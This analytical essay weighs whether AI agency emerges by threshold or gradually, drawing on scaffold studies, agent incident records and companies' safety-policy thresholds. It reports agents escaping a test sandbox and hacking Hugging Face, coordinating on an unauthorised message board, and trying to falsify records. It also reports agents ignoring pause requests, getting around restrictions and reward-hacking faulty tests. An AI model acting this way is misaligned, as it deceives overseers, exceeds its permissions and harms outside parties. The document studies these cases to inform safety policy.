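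The overhang argument was more accurate. It identified new training as one possible route, with fine-tuning models to work in agent scaffolds as an obvious next step. But the gap closed more slowly than its proponents feared. GPT-4's time horizon was about four minutes in March 2023, and almost two years passed before Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about an hour. Some steps were much faster. *Teaching AI to reason* points out that OpenAI announced results for o3 only three months after o1, and that gains can come especially quickly when a method is new.

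### How much do these changes add?

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared many kinds of improvement by converting them into training computation. If a model trained with computation C gets a better score after some improvement, and an unimproved model would need C′ to match it, then

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

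Toolformer, a model trained to use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on several tests even though GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much computation. On those tests, learning to use tools therefore helped Toolformer at least as much as a roughly 20-fold increase in computation would have.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Running cost |
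|---|---|---|---|
| Using tools (Toolformer) | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Thinking step by step | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Agent scaffold (LATS) | More than 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
| Training to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | More than 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | About 0.3% | Unchanged |

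These figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues took them from other people's experiments, and most apply to a narrow set of tasks. But they show how a change that takes little computation can cause a jump. On the logistic curve from the first section, a tenfold gain moves a model one unit to the right. If the model starts one unit below the midpoint, its success rate rises from 27% to 50% on the gradual curve (k = 1), but from 0.005% to 50% on the steep one (k = 10). If computation grows tenfold every two years, the same gain equals two years of scaling. But it counts as a two-year discontinuity only if the earlier trend didn't already include similar improvements arriving steadily.

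Scaffolds for general agent work have added less than you might expect from the table. METR found that OpenAI's training had raised GPT-4's success rate to 30%. It then added more tools, better prompts and a separate model that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step. The success rate rose to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. The AutoGPT scaffold did noticeably worse than METR's simplest loop when both used the same model.

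METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) repeated the comparison with commercial scaffolds, which Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised for their own models. METR's usual scaffolds are ReAct, a simple loop, and Triframe, in which several copies of the model propose and rate actions. METR repeatedly resampled the results to see whether the differences could be due to chance. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples for Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5% of the samples for GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Opus four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon.

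Codex and Claude Code may have failed some of METR's tasks because companies built them for people who check in regularly, whereas the tasks require an agent to work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its work by offering to do more, although there was no user to reply. Opus in Claude Code once reached the last step of its plan, identified its solution as poor, and submitted it anyway. METR acknowledges that better prompts might have helped, and that a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might have done better.

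Starace (2026) found a much larger effect in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. He or she ran five models in three scaffolds on the same questions, and changing only the scaffold shifted one model's accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points. But in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), GPT-4.1 scored about 50% on GAIA in each of two scaffolds, while Claude Opus 4 reached 65% in one of them. These results are compatible if a bad scaffold can hide much of a model's ability but a good one adds little to a decent simple loop. In that case, the greater danger for a safety tester is underestimating a model by choosing an unsuitable scaffold. In METR's preliminary results, Opus 4.5 seemed to do better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, which is a reason to try several scaffolds.

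### Permissions can change overnight

An agent can also gain autonomy when a user gives it more access. *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Muse can send emails, order groceries and call customer service, but needs access to the user's apps and personal information to do so. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that in December 2026 OpenAI let dots sign in to websites through a password manager and gave more users a wallet for purchases they approve.

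Permission to start a task without a prompt is separate from permission to finish it. According to TechSpot, a dot doing research that nobody asked for can use only tools that read information. It therefore can't send messages or change anything in a connected app during that research. Follow-up actions go through separate checks. OpenAI could relax any of these limits without retraining the model.

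Suppose an agent takes 40 important actions a week and gets 1% of them wrong. If its user reviews every action and catches 90% of the mistakes, about one mistake gets through every 25 weeks. If the user then lets the agent act without asking, one gets through about every two and a half weeks. Mistakes get through ten times as often, even though the agent's competence hasn't changed.

It can be hard to tell afterwards whether an agent exceeded its permissions or merely used them. In September 2026 a user, Matt Robb, asked Muse to handle a sale on Facebook Marketplace. By Robb's account, Muse agreed a price, gave the buyer his address and arranged a pickup, and he found out only after the buyer had come to the building. TechSpot says that Muse gave out the address without permission, but Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, notes that Robb may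 have authorised it without realising and that Meta was still investigating. Robb then changed Muse's permissions with a single sentence, telling it to check before agreeing to any more pickups.

Other companies can take away an agent's power just as quickly. When Amazon blocked Muse from its website, Muse could no longer shop there, however good it was at shopping.

Permissions will usually spread gradually across a population because people connect their accounts at different times. Changing a default is more abrupt. When OpenAI extended dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide, it also enabled them by default for large organisations, so many people gained access at once to a more autonomous assistant.

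### Which changes produce jumps?

| Change | What can jump | Along which axis |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a bad scaffold | Measured competence | Calendar time, within days |
| Reinforcement learning on long tasks | Competence, and habits such as backtracking | Steps within a training run, or from one release to the next |
| Connecting an account | One agent's efficacy and autonomy | Permissions, within minutes |
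| Changing a default | Autonomy across many users | Calendar time, within a day |

All four can happen without any additional pre-training. On a chart with pre-training computation on the horizontal axis, GPT-4's rise from 5% to 30% would be a vertical line. METR's chart uses release dates instead, so its trend already includes gains from later training. Those gains have made the trend steeper without producing a clear jump. Neither chart shows permissions. Users may still grant more of them some time after agents become more competent, if many behave like the office manager who stops checking an agent's paperwork once errors become rare enough.

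## What surprises does each view predict, and what has happened?

A new scaffold, more training or broader permissions can change an agent's behavior within days, so some changes will be sudden whether or not agency has a threshold. The two views make different predictions about what comes before a sudden change and how far it spreads.

If an unrequested behaviour follows a steep logistic curve, models below the midpoint almost never show it. A threshold therefore predicts few precursors, which are weaker or partial forms of a behaviour that appear before the full one. The first serious case should be far worse than anything before it. If the cause is a new mechanism inside the model that is not tied to one kind of task, the behaviour should also appear in many unrelated settings at once.

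If the curve is gradual, models well below the midpoint already show the behaviour fairly often. Early examples should be numerous and mostly clumsy, and they should become more frequent with each generation of models. People who follow test results closely will see the trend, so mainly people who don't follow them should be surprised.

| | Threshold | Gradual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first serious case | Almost nothing | Many partial or failed versions |
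| Frequency | Near zero, then high | Rises over several generations |
| Severity | One large leap | A series of smaller steps |
| Settings | Many unrelated ones at once | A few at first, then more |
| Who is surprised | Nearly everyone | Mostly people who weren't watching |

### Why a surprise proves little by itself

An agent does something serious that nobody asked for only if it has the ability, the propensity and the opportunity. If the three are independent, then

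chance per run = ability × propensity × opportunity

In this table, ability is the chance that the agent would succeed if it tried, propensity is the chance that it tries when it can, and opportunity is the share of runs in which the setting allows it. The numbers are invented.

| | Ability | Propensity | Opportunity | Cases in 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 1% | 1% | 1 |
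| Ability doubles | 20% | 1% | 1% | 2 |
| All three double | 20% | 2% | 2% | 8 |
| Testers switch off most safeguards | 10% | 1% | 50% | 50 |

The model does not change in the last row, but someone who saw only the fiftyfold increase in the number of cases might conclude that agents had crossed a threshold.

CyberScoop reports that OpenAI found its models' propensity to compromise computer infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. A model's propensity can change while its weights stay the same, so it depends on the setting as well as the model.

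Greater use can also produce the first case of a behavior. If the behavior has a one in 100,000 chance of appearing in each run, a company that does 1,000 runs has a 1% chance of seeing it at least once, and one that does 100,000 runs has a 63% chance.

Even a leap in severity can happen without any change in the underlying process. In many countries, the number of cities above a given size halves when that size doubles. If the severity of AI incidents followed the same distribution, there would be a 10% chance that the worst incident so far was at least ten times as bad as the second worst. Nobody knows what distribution AI incidents follow, but one extreme case is weaker evidence of a change in the underlying process than it seems.

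### Forty-four precursors

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. METR collected them for a risk report covering February and March 2026. METR scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). Each scale has four tiers, ranging from behaviour within the task's bounds to resistance to people who are investigating the agent or trying to shut it down.

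Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. This is roughly what clumsy early versions of such behavior would look like.

The collection is much weaker evidence of how often these cases occur. Eighteen come from METR's own tests, where it picked the most interesting of more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating. Another 21 come from documents Anthropic published about three of its models, including 13 about Claude Mythos Preview. A company that reports more candidly will seem to have worse agents. METR also can't rule out much more severe cases that companies missed or didn't disclose.

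In its May 2026 risk report, METR assessed ability, motive and safeguards separately, much like the three factors above. It concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. METR judged that the agents couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. On hard tasks, agents "routinely" overreached or deceived people to finish the work or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

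METR also made a forecast. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

### What surprised the investigators

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in an isolated environment. The agents left that environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to try to cheat on the test.

Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR spent six days investigating at OpenAI with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control. Based on earlier cases, Cotra initially thought that a few agents had probably got out separately, or that one agent had started several helpers, and that they had gone looking for the answers. Cotra thought reports of agents leaving notes for one another might be a garbled account of something ordinary.

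They found something much larger. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes about 1,200 agents that ran in separate environments but used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat. More than 50 agents had posted on it within a few hours of the first message, and about 700 eventually joined the attack on Hugging Face.

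The agents' aims also differed from what Cotra had expected. They found a general way to cheat within four hours, but then spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate, partly by trying to alter the records of their actions. Some sacrificed their own chance of passing to gather information for the others. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* quotes Cotra comparing them to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage to swap it. Most of this effort was wasted. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents believed the automatic scorer would check how they had found their answers, but the version OpenAI was using didn't.

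Cotra called the incident far more severe than any earlier public case, in both the agents' motivations and what they achieved. Six months earlier, a typical public case of reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing what it was meant to achieve) involved a single agent editing a test or opening a file of answers. The new case involved more agents, which cooperated more closely, pursued more ambitious and longer-lasting projects, and tried harder to conceal what they did. Cotra said that, compared with the earlier cases, it felt more than halfway to an AI takeover.

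"Halfway" is hard to interpret without a scale, and some of the severity came from the number of agents. A thousand agents can do far more than one, even if each is no more inclined to cheat. But the concealment and the willingness to help other agents at a cost were new kinds of behavior, at least among publicly known cases. Cotra follows this subject professionally, so a surprise of this size is some evidence for a leap.

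The evidence is limited because the investigators had six days to examine more than 70,000 messages and files, so they relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the attack. They don't think that agent deceived them, but can't confirm this. They also found signs of clumsiness, since the attempts they saw to fake records were easy to notice. Agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people as opposed to the scorer. OpenAI describes agents getting in each other's way and ignoring requests to pause.

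### What came before July

The investigators mostly examined events from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's account starts two months earlier, which makes the incident look less abrupt. The table combines that account with Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
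| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the test can continue |
| 4 July | Heavy activity by agents causes an internal service to fail |
| 8 July | OpenAI has repaired the service, and agents start a new message board |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |

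OpenAI also reviewed the training of the model mainly responsible. During one training run, agents increasingly probed off-limits parts of their environment, and unauthorised communication between agents became more common. Training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour. The gradual view predicts these rising rates, which also fit the increase in reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues found in o3.

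OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day before the company disclosed its part in the attack, describes similar but milder behaviour in a different OpenAI model, built to work for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and reported back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. It once spent an hour getting around a restriction to post a result publicly, although its instructions were to share it only inside the company. OpenAI's existing tests had missed this tendency. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures it had seen, and later restored limited access with closer monitoring.

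A steady increase in persistence could explain why one model stops and another carries on, even though the change looks like a threshold. Suppose a model that keeps trying has a constant chance per minute of getting past some restriction, and needs an hour on average.

| How long the model keeps trying | Chance of getting past the restriction |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 3% |
| 10 minutes | 15% |
| 1 hour | 63% |
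| 5 hours | 99% |

A ten-minute test would usually show a well-behaved model, even if the model would misbehave in a five-hour run. Developers who want agents to finish long tasks train them to be persistent, which could move the agents down this table without the developers intending it.

Close observers were not surprised by the milder failures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, wrote that "everything is going as predicted" and that none of the behaviour was exactly unexpected. This is weak evidence that the people who are surprised are those who weren't watching. Safety researchers had predicted for years that capable systems would work around restrictions to finish their tasks, but predicting a kind of behaviour is different from predicting when it will arrive or how fast it will get worse. Someone who had long expected a sudden disaster also wouldn't be surprised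 when it came.

The clearest case of people not watching was inside OpenAI. According to the company, the leaders who dealt with the service failure in early July didn't know about the message board that another team had seen in May. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes another episode from May, in which OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki to exchange messages. OpenAI seems to have known about it for months before it became public in September. Cotra measured the leap against public cases from six months earlier, but it was smaller compared with what OpenAI's own systems had recorded since May.

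### Did the agents only do what OpenAI asked?

*The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, who denied that the system had run amok: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." On this reading, the agents hacked because OpenAI gave them a hacking test and loosened the safeguards that normally block hacking, and they had become better at achieving an assigned goal without acquiring goals of their own.

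Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, replied that "rogue" fits if it means behaviour far beyond what the developer intended. Breaking into another company was plainly an unacceptable way to complete the task. The two positions are compatible, because people can assign a goal without authorising every means of reaching it.

OpenAI's findings about the test support Woodward. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. In July, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. The agents mostly misbehaved when they kept working on tasks they had no known legitimate way to solve.

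Other findings count against Woodward's description, which dates from the day after OpenAI disclosed its part. Some agents stopped their own tasks and began gathering access and information for the group. Some wrote in their reasoning that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised. One held back for that reason, and another agent then posted a message telling it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. Nobody had asked the agents to do any of this, although it all came from trying to pass the test. They did more than obey, because they formed new sub-goals, but those sub-goals served an assigned goal rather than one of their own.

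Observers also blamed different factors in the product. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Stokel-Walker that companies had run tests like this for years and that the change was in the models' ability. Stephen Casper of Harvard pointed to poor isolation and monitoring, which gave the models opportunity. Cotra told Axios that better isolation alone is a "losing battle" if agents keep the same motives while their abilities grow, a view that makes propensity the main concern.

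The formula shows why Cotra could be right. Cutting opportunity tenfold cuts the number of cases tenfold. But if ability doubles every four months, the number returns to its earlier level in a little over 13 months, as long as ability doesn't approach 100% first. Growing ability would offset a cut in propensity in the same way, but more capable agents may also find new opportunities, which would undo the gains from better isolation sooner.

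### Groups that change when their members don't

The agents in July could read one another's messages. OpenAI hadn't intended this, and its tests of single agents couldn't have covered it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how much difference this can make. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and fixed the design and predictions of each experiment in advance.

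Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which was faulty and would fail an honest solution. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, and an agent could stop and report the fault instead. Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Other agents could open a record of their teammates' work. Of these, 4% cheated when the record contained only honest work, and 94% cheated when it showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

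Rejecting cheats deterred later agents less than one might expect. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents took the record as permission to cheat and also learned from it how to cheat, and that a rejection removes only the permission. The effect varied greatly between models. Seeing a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% for one version of GPT-5.6. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

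Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and made one agent in each network cheat in every round. The share of cheaters among the others rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Some problems may have tempted whole networks to cheat, which could explain part of this gap, so Vaid's experiments that controlled what each agent saw are better evidence of cause. When honest agents posted warnings, the share of cheaters after three rounds was only 12%.

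A simplified model shows how a network can have a threshold even if its members don't. Suppose an agent never cheats unless a neighbour cheated in the previous round, and then cheats with probability b. If neighbours are random and each agent has six, the share of cheaters c in the long run satisfies

c = b(1 − (1 − c)⁶)

When c is small, the right side is about 6bc, so cheating spreads only if b is greater than 1/6, or about 17%.

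| Chance of cheating after seeing a cheating neighbour | Share of agents that cheat in the long run |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0% |
| 15% | 0% |
| 20% | 7% |
| 30% | 24% |
| 44% | 42% |

An agent whose chance of copying a cheat rose from 15% to 20% would look almost the same in a test, but in a network of such agents, some cheating would persist indefinitely instead of all of it dying out.

Conformity can make the change in a group more abrupt. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeatedly told each agent in a group what the others thought and asked it to choose between two opinions. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions. The chance of choosing the first opinion closely followed

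P(m) = ½(1 + tanh(β(m + h)))

where m runs from −1, if everyone else holds the second opinion, to +1, if everyone holds the first. β is how strongly the agent follows the majority, and h is its own preference for the first opinion.

Suppose β is 2 and most of a large group starts out holding the opinion that its members don't prefer. The formula implies that the group keeps that opinion if h is below about 0.27 and otherwise switches to the preferred one. Facing a 95% majority, an agent with h = 0.25 chooses its preferred opinion 6.9% of the time, and one with h = 0.28 chooses it 7.7% of the time. A tester would hardly notice this difference between individual agents, but it determines which opinion the group ends up holding. In one simulation, De Marzo and colleagues started with a group of 50 agents and added 35 that never changed their opinion. The group switched to the added agents' opinion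 and kept it after they left.

These experiments concern stated opinions, so they don't show that groups of agents will flip into serious misbehaviour. Vaid's networks took several rounds to change, and the change didn't last. When the same networks moved on to a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Individual agents' behaviour did jump when their surroundings changed, even though their weights stayed the same. A similar jump could explain how the July message board went from one agent to more than 50 within hours, although nobody has tested this with the models involved.

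### Which predictions held?

The threshold view's prediction of few precursors held up badly. Dozens of documented cases came before the July incident, as did two months of warning signs at OpenAI and a public forecast by METR. A defender of the threshold view could reply that these were cases of cheating on assigned tasks, and that the threshold that matters is agents pursuing long-term goals of their own, which hasn't happened yet. Nothing in the record rules this out, but it would also mean that the July incident can't count as evidence for that threshold.

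Incidents seem to have become more frequent, as the gradual view predicts. oracore.dev's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* describes a study of transcripts that users had shared on X. The study found 698 credible incidents of scheming or similar behaviour between October 2025 and March 2026, with a 4.9-fold increase over the period, while online discussion of scheming grew 1.7-fold. Some of the rise surely reflects greater use of agents. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found that agents seriously weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of one set of coding sessions. If that rate stayed constant, doubling the number of sessions would double the number of cases, with no change in the agents.

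The prediction of a leap in severity did better. The July incident was far more severe than earlier public cases and surprised people who study them. OpenAI's records fill in part of the gap between those cases and the incident. The rest of the gap coincided with several simultaneous changes: a more persistent model, training that had rewarded similar behaviour, weaker safeguards and a channel between agents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators of serious incidents to ask whether the misbehaviour emerged suddenly. The August investigation was too narrow to settle this.

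It is less clear whether the behaviour appeared in many settings at once. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, and *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) reported that agents from two companies had taken unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation. By late September, OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes, according to *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026). Companies search harder after a scandal, so what looks like a sudden, widespread change may be a cluster of reports about events spread over many months. The best-documented cases are also similar, mostly involving capable agents taking hard tests for a score. A new general mechanism should show up just as readily in ordinary, unscored work.

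## How do safety rules draw lines on a continuous scale?

AI companies have to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, whether or not agency has a threshold. Most of the leading companies do this by setting their own thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published policies, and capability thresholds are among the elements it compares. A threshold rule specifies a level of ability, how to tell whether a model has reached it, and which safeguards are then required.

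People choose where to draw such a line, as they do with the age of legal adulthood. Anthropic acknowledges this about its own rules in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which explains that in 2025 the company stopped promising to define each next level in advance, partly because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels."

### Three companies, three lines

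The three best-known frameworks all have a line for AI that speeds up AI research, but they put it in different places.

| | Main line for AI research | What is due |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or AI doubles the rate of progress | Ambitious security projects, monitoring of all AI development, alignment tests, published reports with outside review |
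| OpenAI, April 2025 | A superhuman AI researcher, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | "Critical capability levels" for machine learning research | Tighter security, and a safety case before wide release or high-risk internal use |

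OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also has a lower line, which a model reaches when its help is equivalent to giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds "alert thresholds", which a model should cross before it reaches a critical level.

A company whose progress had doubled would be at Anthropic's line but well short of OpenAI's, which is set at a fivefold increase. The comparison is rough because the two companies measure progress differently, but no fact about AI makes two a more correct choice than five.

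None of these lines marks agency itself. OpenAI treats long-range autonomy and a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as research topics that aren't yet ready for thresholds. Google DeepMind has a lower "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances). Anthropic comes closest, with a threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for "autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". A company could cross that line just by giving an existing model more access.

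### "May imminently meet"

In early November 2026, Anthropic said in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra read Anthropic's policy alongside METR's assessment of the company and concluded that the company had already met the threshold.

Under the policy, acceleration counts as dramatic if:

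1. Anthropic observes or expects twice the rate of progress, compared both with the rate it would otherwise expect and with the fastest it sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.
2. It is plausible that automated research is a substantial cause of the doubling.
3. Because of this, the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

"Twice the rate" means two years of progress in one. If training computation and the efficiency of methods each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is ninefold, so twice the rate would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling the ninefold gain to 18-fold would be only about 1.3 times the normal rate.

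Anthropic's estimate was very close to the line. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's public report in August described AI as speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators.

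No available measurement can separate 1.97 from 2. METR's later interval for the speedup ran from about 1.3 to 3. With uncertainty about that wide, the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is roughly 47% if the best estimate is 1.97 and roughly 53% if it is 2.03. Moving from the first estimate to the second would put Anthropic on the other side of its line, although the evidence would have hardly changed.

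The choice of baseline matters more. The index METR used has recently risen at 1.9 times its old rate of 15 points a year. If the fastest stretch over three generations had been 17 points a year, using that as the baseline would lower the ratio to 1.7. The third condition is also open to dispute. Cotra expects the acceleration to compound, but Davidson saw only moderate evidence that it would sustain itself.

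Cotra hadn't seen the unredacted assessment, and under the policy Anthropic determines whether the threshold is met. But the word "expects" supports Cotra's view. The first condition requires only that the company expects the doubling, and a company that warns it may imminently meet the threshold is close to expecting it. The two sides broadly agree about how fast AI is improving but disagree about how to apply the definition to a borderline case.

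Anthropic revised that definition in April 2026 and again in July, when it wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July version excludes cases in which AI only offsets a slowdown. For example, if progress would have halved without AI but stays constant with it, AI has doubled the rate, but the company hasn't crossed the threshold. This exclusion makes sense for a rule meant to detect runaway acceleration, but the revisions also show that a company can change its own threshold as its models approach it.

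Once a model crosses the line, Anthropic must get an outside review of any risk report with significant redactions. If it also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, it must delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. Crossing a line doesn't by itself make a model dangerous. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had crossed their early warning threshold, but agreed that they posed little catastrophic risk.

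OpenAI had a similar dispute over hacking after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Its framework reserves the top level, Critical, for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who thought OpenAI had to explain how the threshold worked if the attack didn't qualify. Fortune also reported that the attack might not qualify if the threshold requires a model to exploit a more serious class of flaw. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named a newer model, Astra, as the company's first at the Critical level.

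### How far can ability move between tests?

A company that tests its models at intervals needs a safety margin, because a model just below the line today may have a successor well above it by the next test. If ability doubles every d months and the next test is t months away, it grows by a factor of

2^(t/d)

METR recently estimated that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of about 1.8 in three months and 3.2 in six.

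| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 4 months | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 3.6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 |

Suppose a company decides that agents with a 40-hour horizon need stronger safeguards. If it tests every six months, it should raise the alarm at 40/3.2, or about 12.6 hours. If the safeguards then take four months to build, that threshold falls to about 5.8 hours.

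In 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between comprehensive assessments from three months to six because it had found that the shorter interval led teams to run frequent tests instead of better ones. It also dropped a fixed sixfold buffer, because the science of testing wasn't mature enough for the company to determine how large a buffer should be. Its current policy calls for a risk report every three to six months, with extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. Google DeepMind may test more often, or move its alert thresholds, if faster progress makes its safety buffer too small.

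These margins depend on good measurements, but the high end of METR's uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 12 times the low end, a much larger difference than six months of growth would produce.

They also depend on the next six months resembling the last six. Suppose an agent has a ten-hour horizon, below the alarm at 12.6 hours. On the old trend it will reach about 32 hours by the next test, still below the line. If a new mechanism instead multiplies its horizon by ten, it will reach 100 hours and pass the line without first setting off the alarm. A wider margin doesn't solve this. To allow for a hundredfold leap, the company would have to set the alarm at 24 minutes, which leading models had passed by early 2025. The alarm would have been on ever since, so the company couldn't use it to tell when a leap was coming.

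The logistic curve from the first section leads to the same conclusion. Suppose the alarm goes off when a model succeeds at a dangerous task 10% of the time, the line is at 50%, and training computation grows tenfold every two years. On the gradual curve (k = 1), the company has about four years and five months between the alarm and the line. On the steep curve (k = 10), it has a little over five months, so a model could pass both levels between tests held six months apart.

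### What each view recommends

If agency grows gradually, companies should test often, set several lines instead of one, and tighten safeguards a little at each. Google DeepMind moved toward this in April 2026 by adding tracked levels below some of its critical levels. Its framework also lets the company raise an alert threshold when a model reaches that threshold but still seems far from the critical level. Raising the threshold is risky unless the remaining distance will take time to cover.

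Someone who expects an abrupt change should want safeguards in place before training begins, because a test may reveal the change too late. Some of what OpenAI did in the summer of 2026 fits this advice. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. For models above a certain level of ability, it now monitors all reinforcement learning with tools and aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. It estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as the activity it monitors. Thirty minutes is much shorter than six months, but monitoring can only catch behaviour that it recognises.

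### Amodei's waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes legislation that would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models. Amodei argues that this is "often treated as a binary when in fact it is a broad spectrum", from AI that writes code for filtering data to AI that builds its own successor without human involvement. The law would therefore have to draw a line somewhere in between. A company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic will unilaterally wait 14 days as an experiment.

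The most common objection is that the wait is too short. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is small because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These estimates aren't independent, since both come from models built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group Lifland belongs to.

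A simpler calculation shows what the delay depends on. During a wait of w days, researchers do work that they could have done faster with the new model, so each wait costs them

w × (1 − old speed / new speed)

| Research speed with the new model, compared with the old one | Delay from one 60-day wait |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | about 5 days |
| 1.5 times | 20 days |
| 2 times | 30 days |
| 10 times | 54 days |

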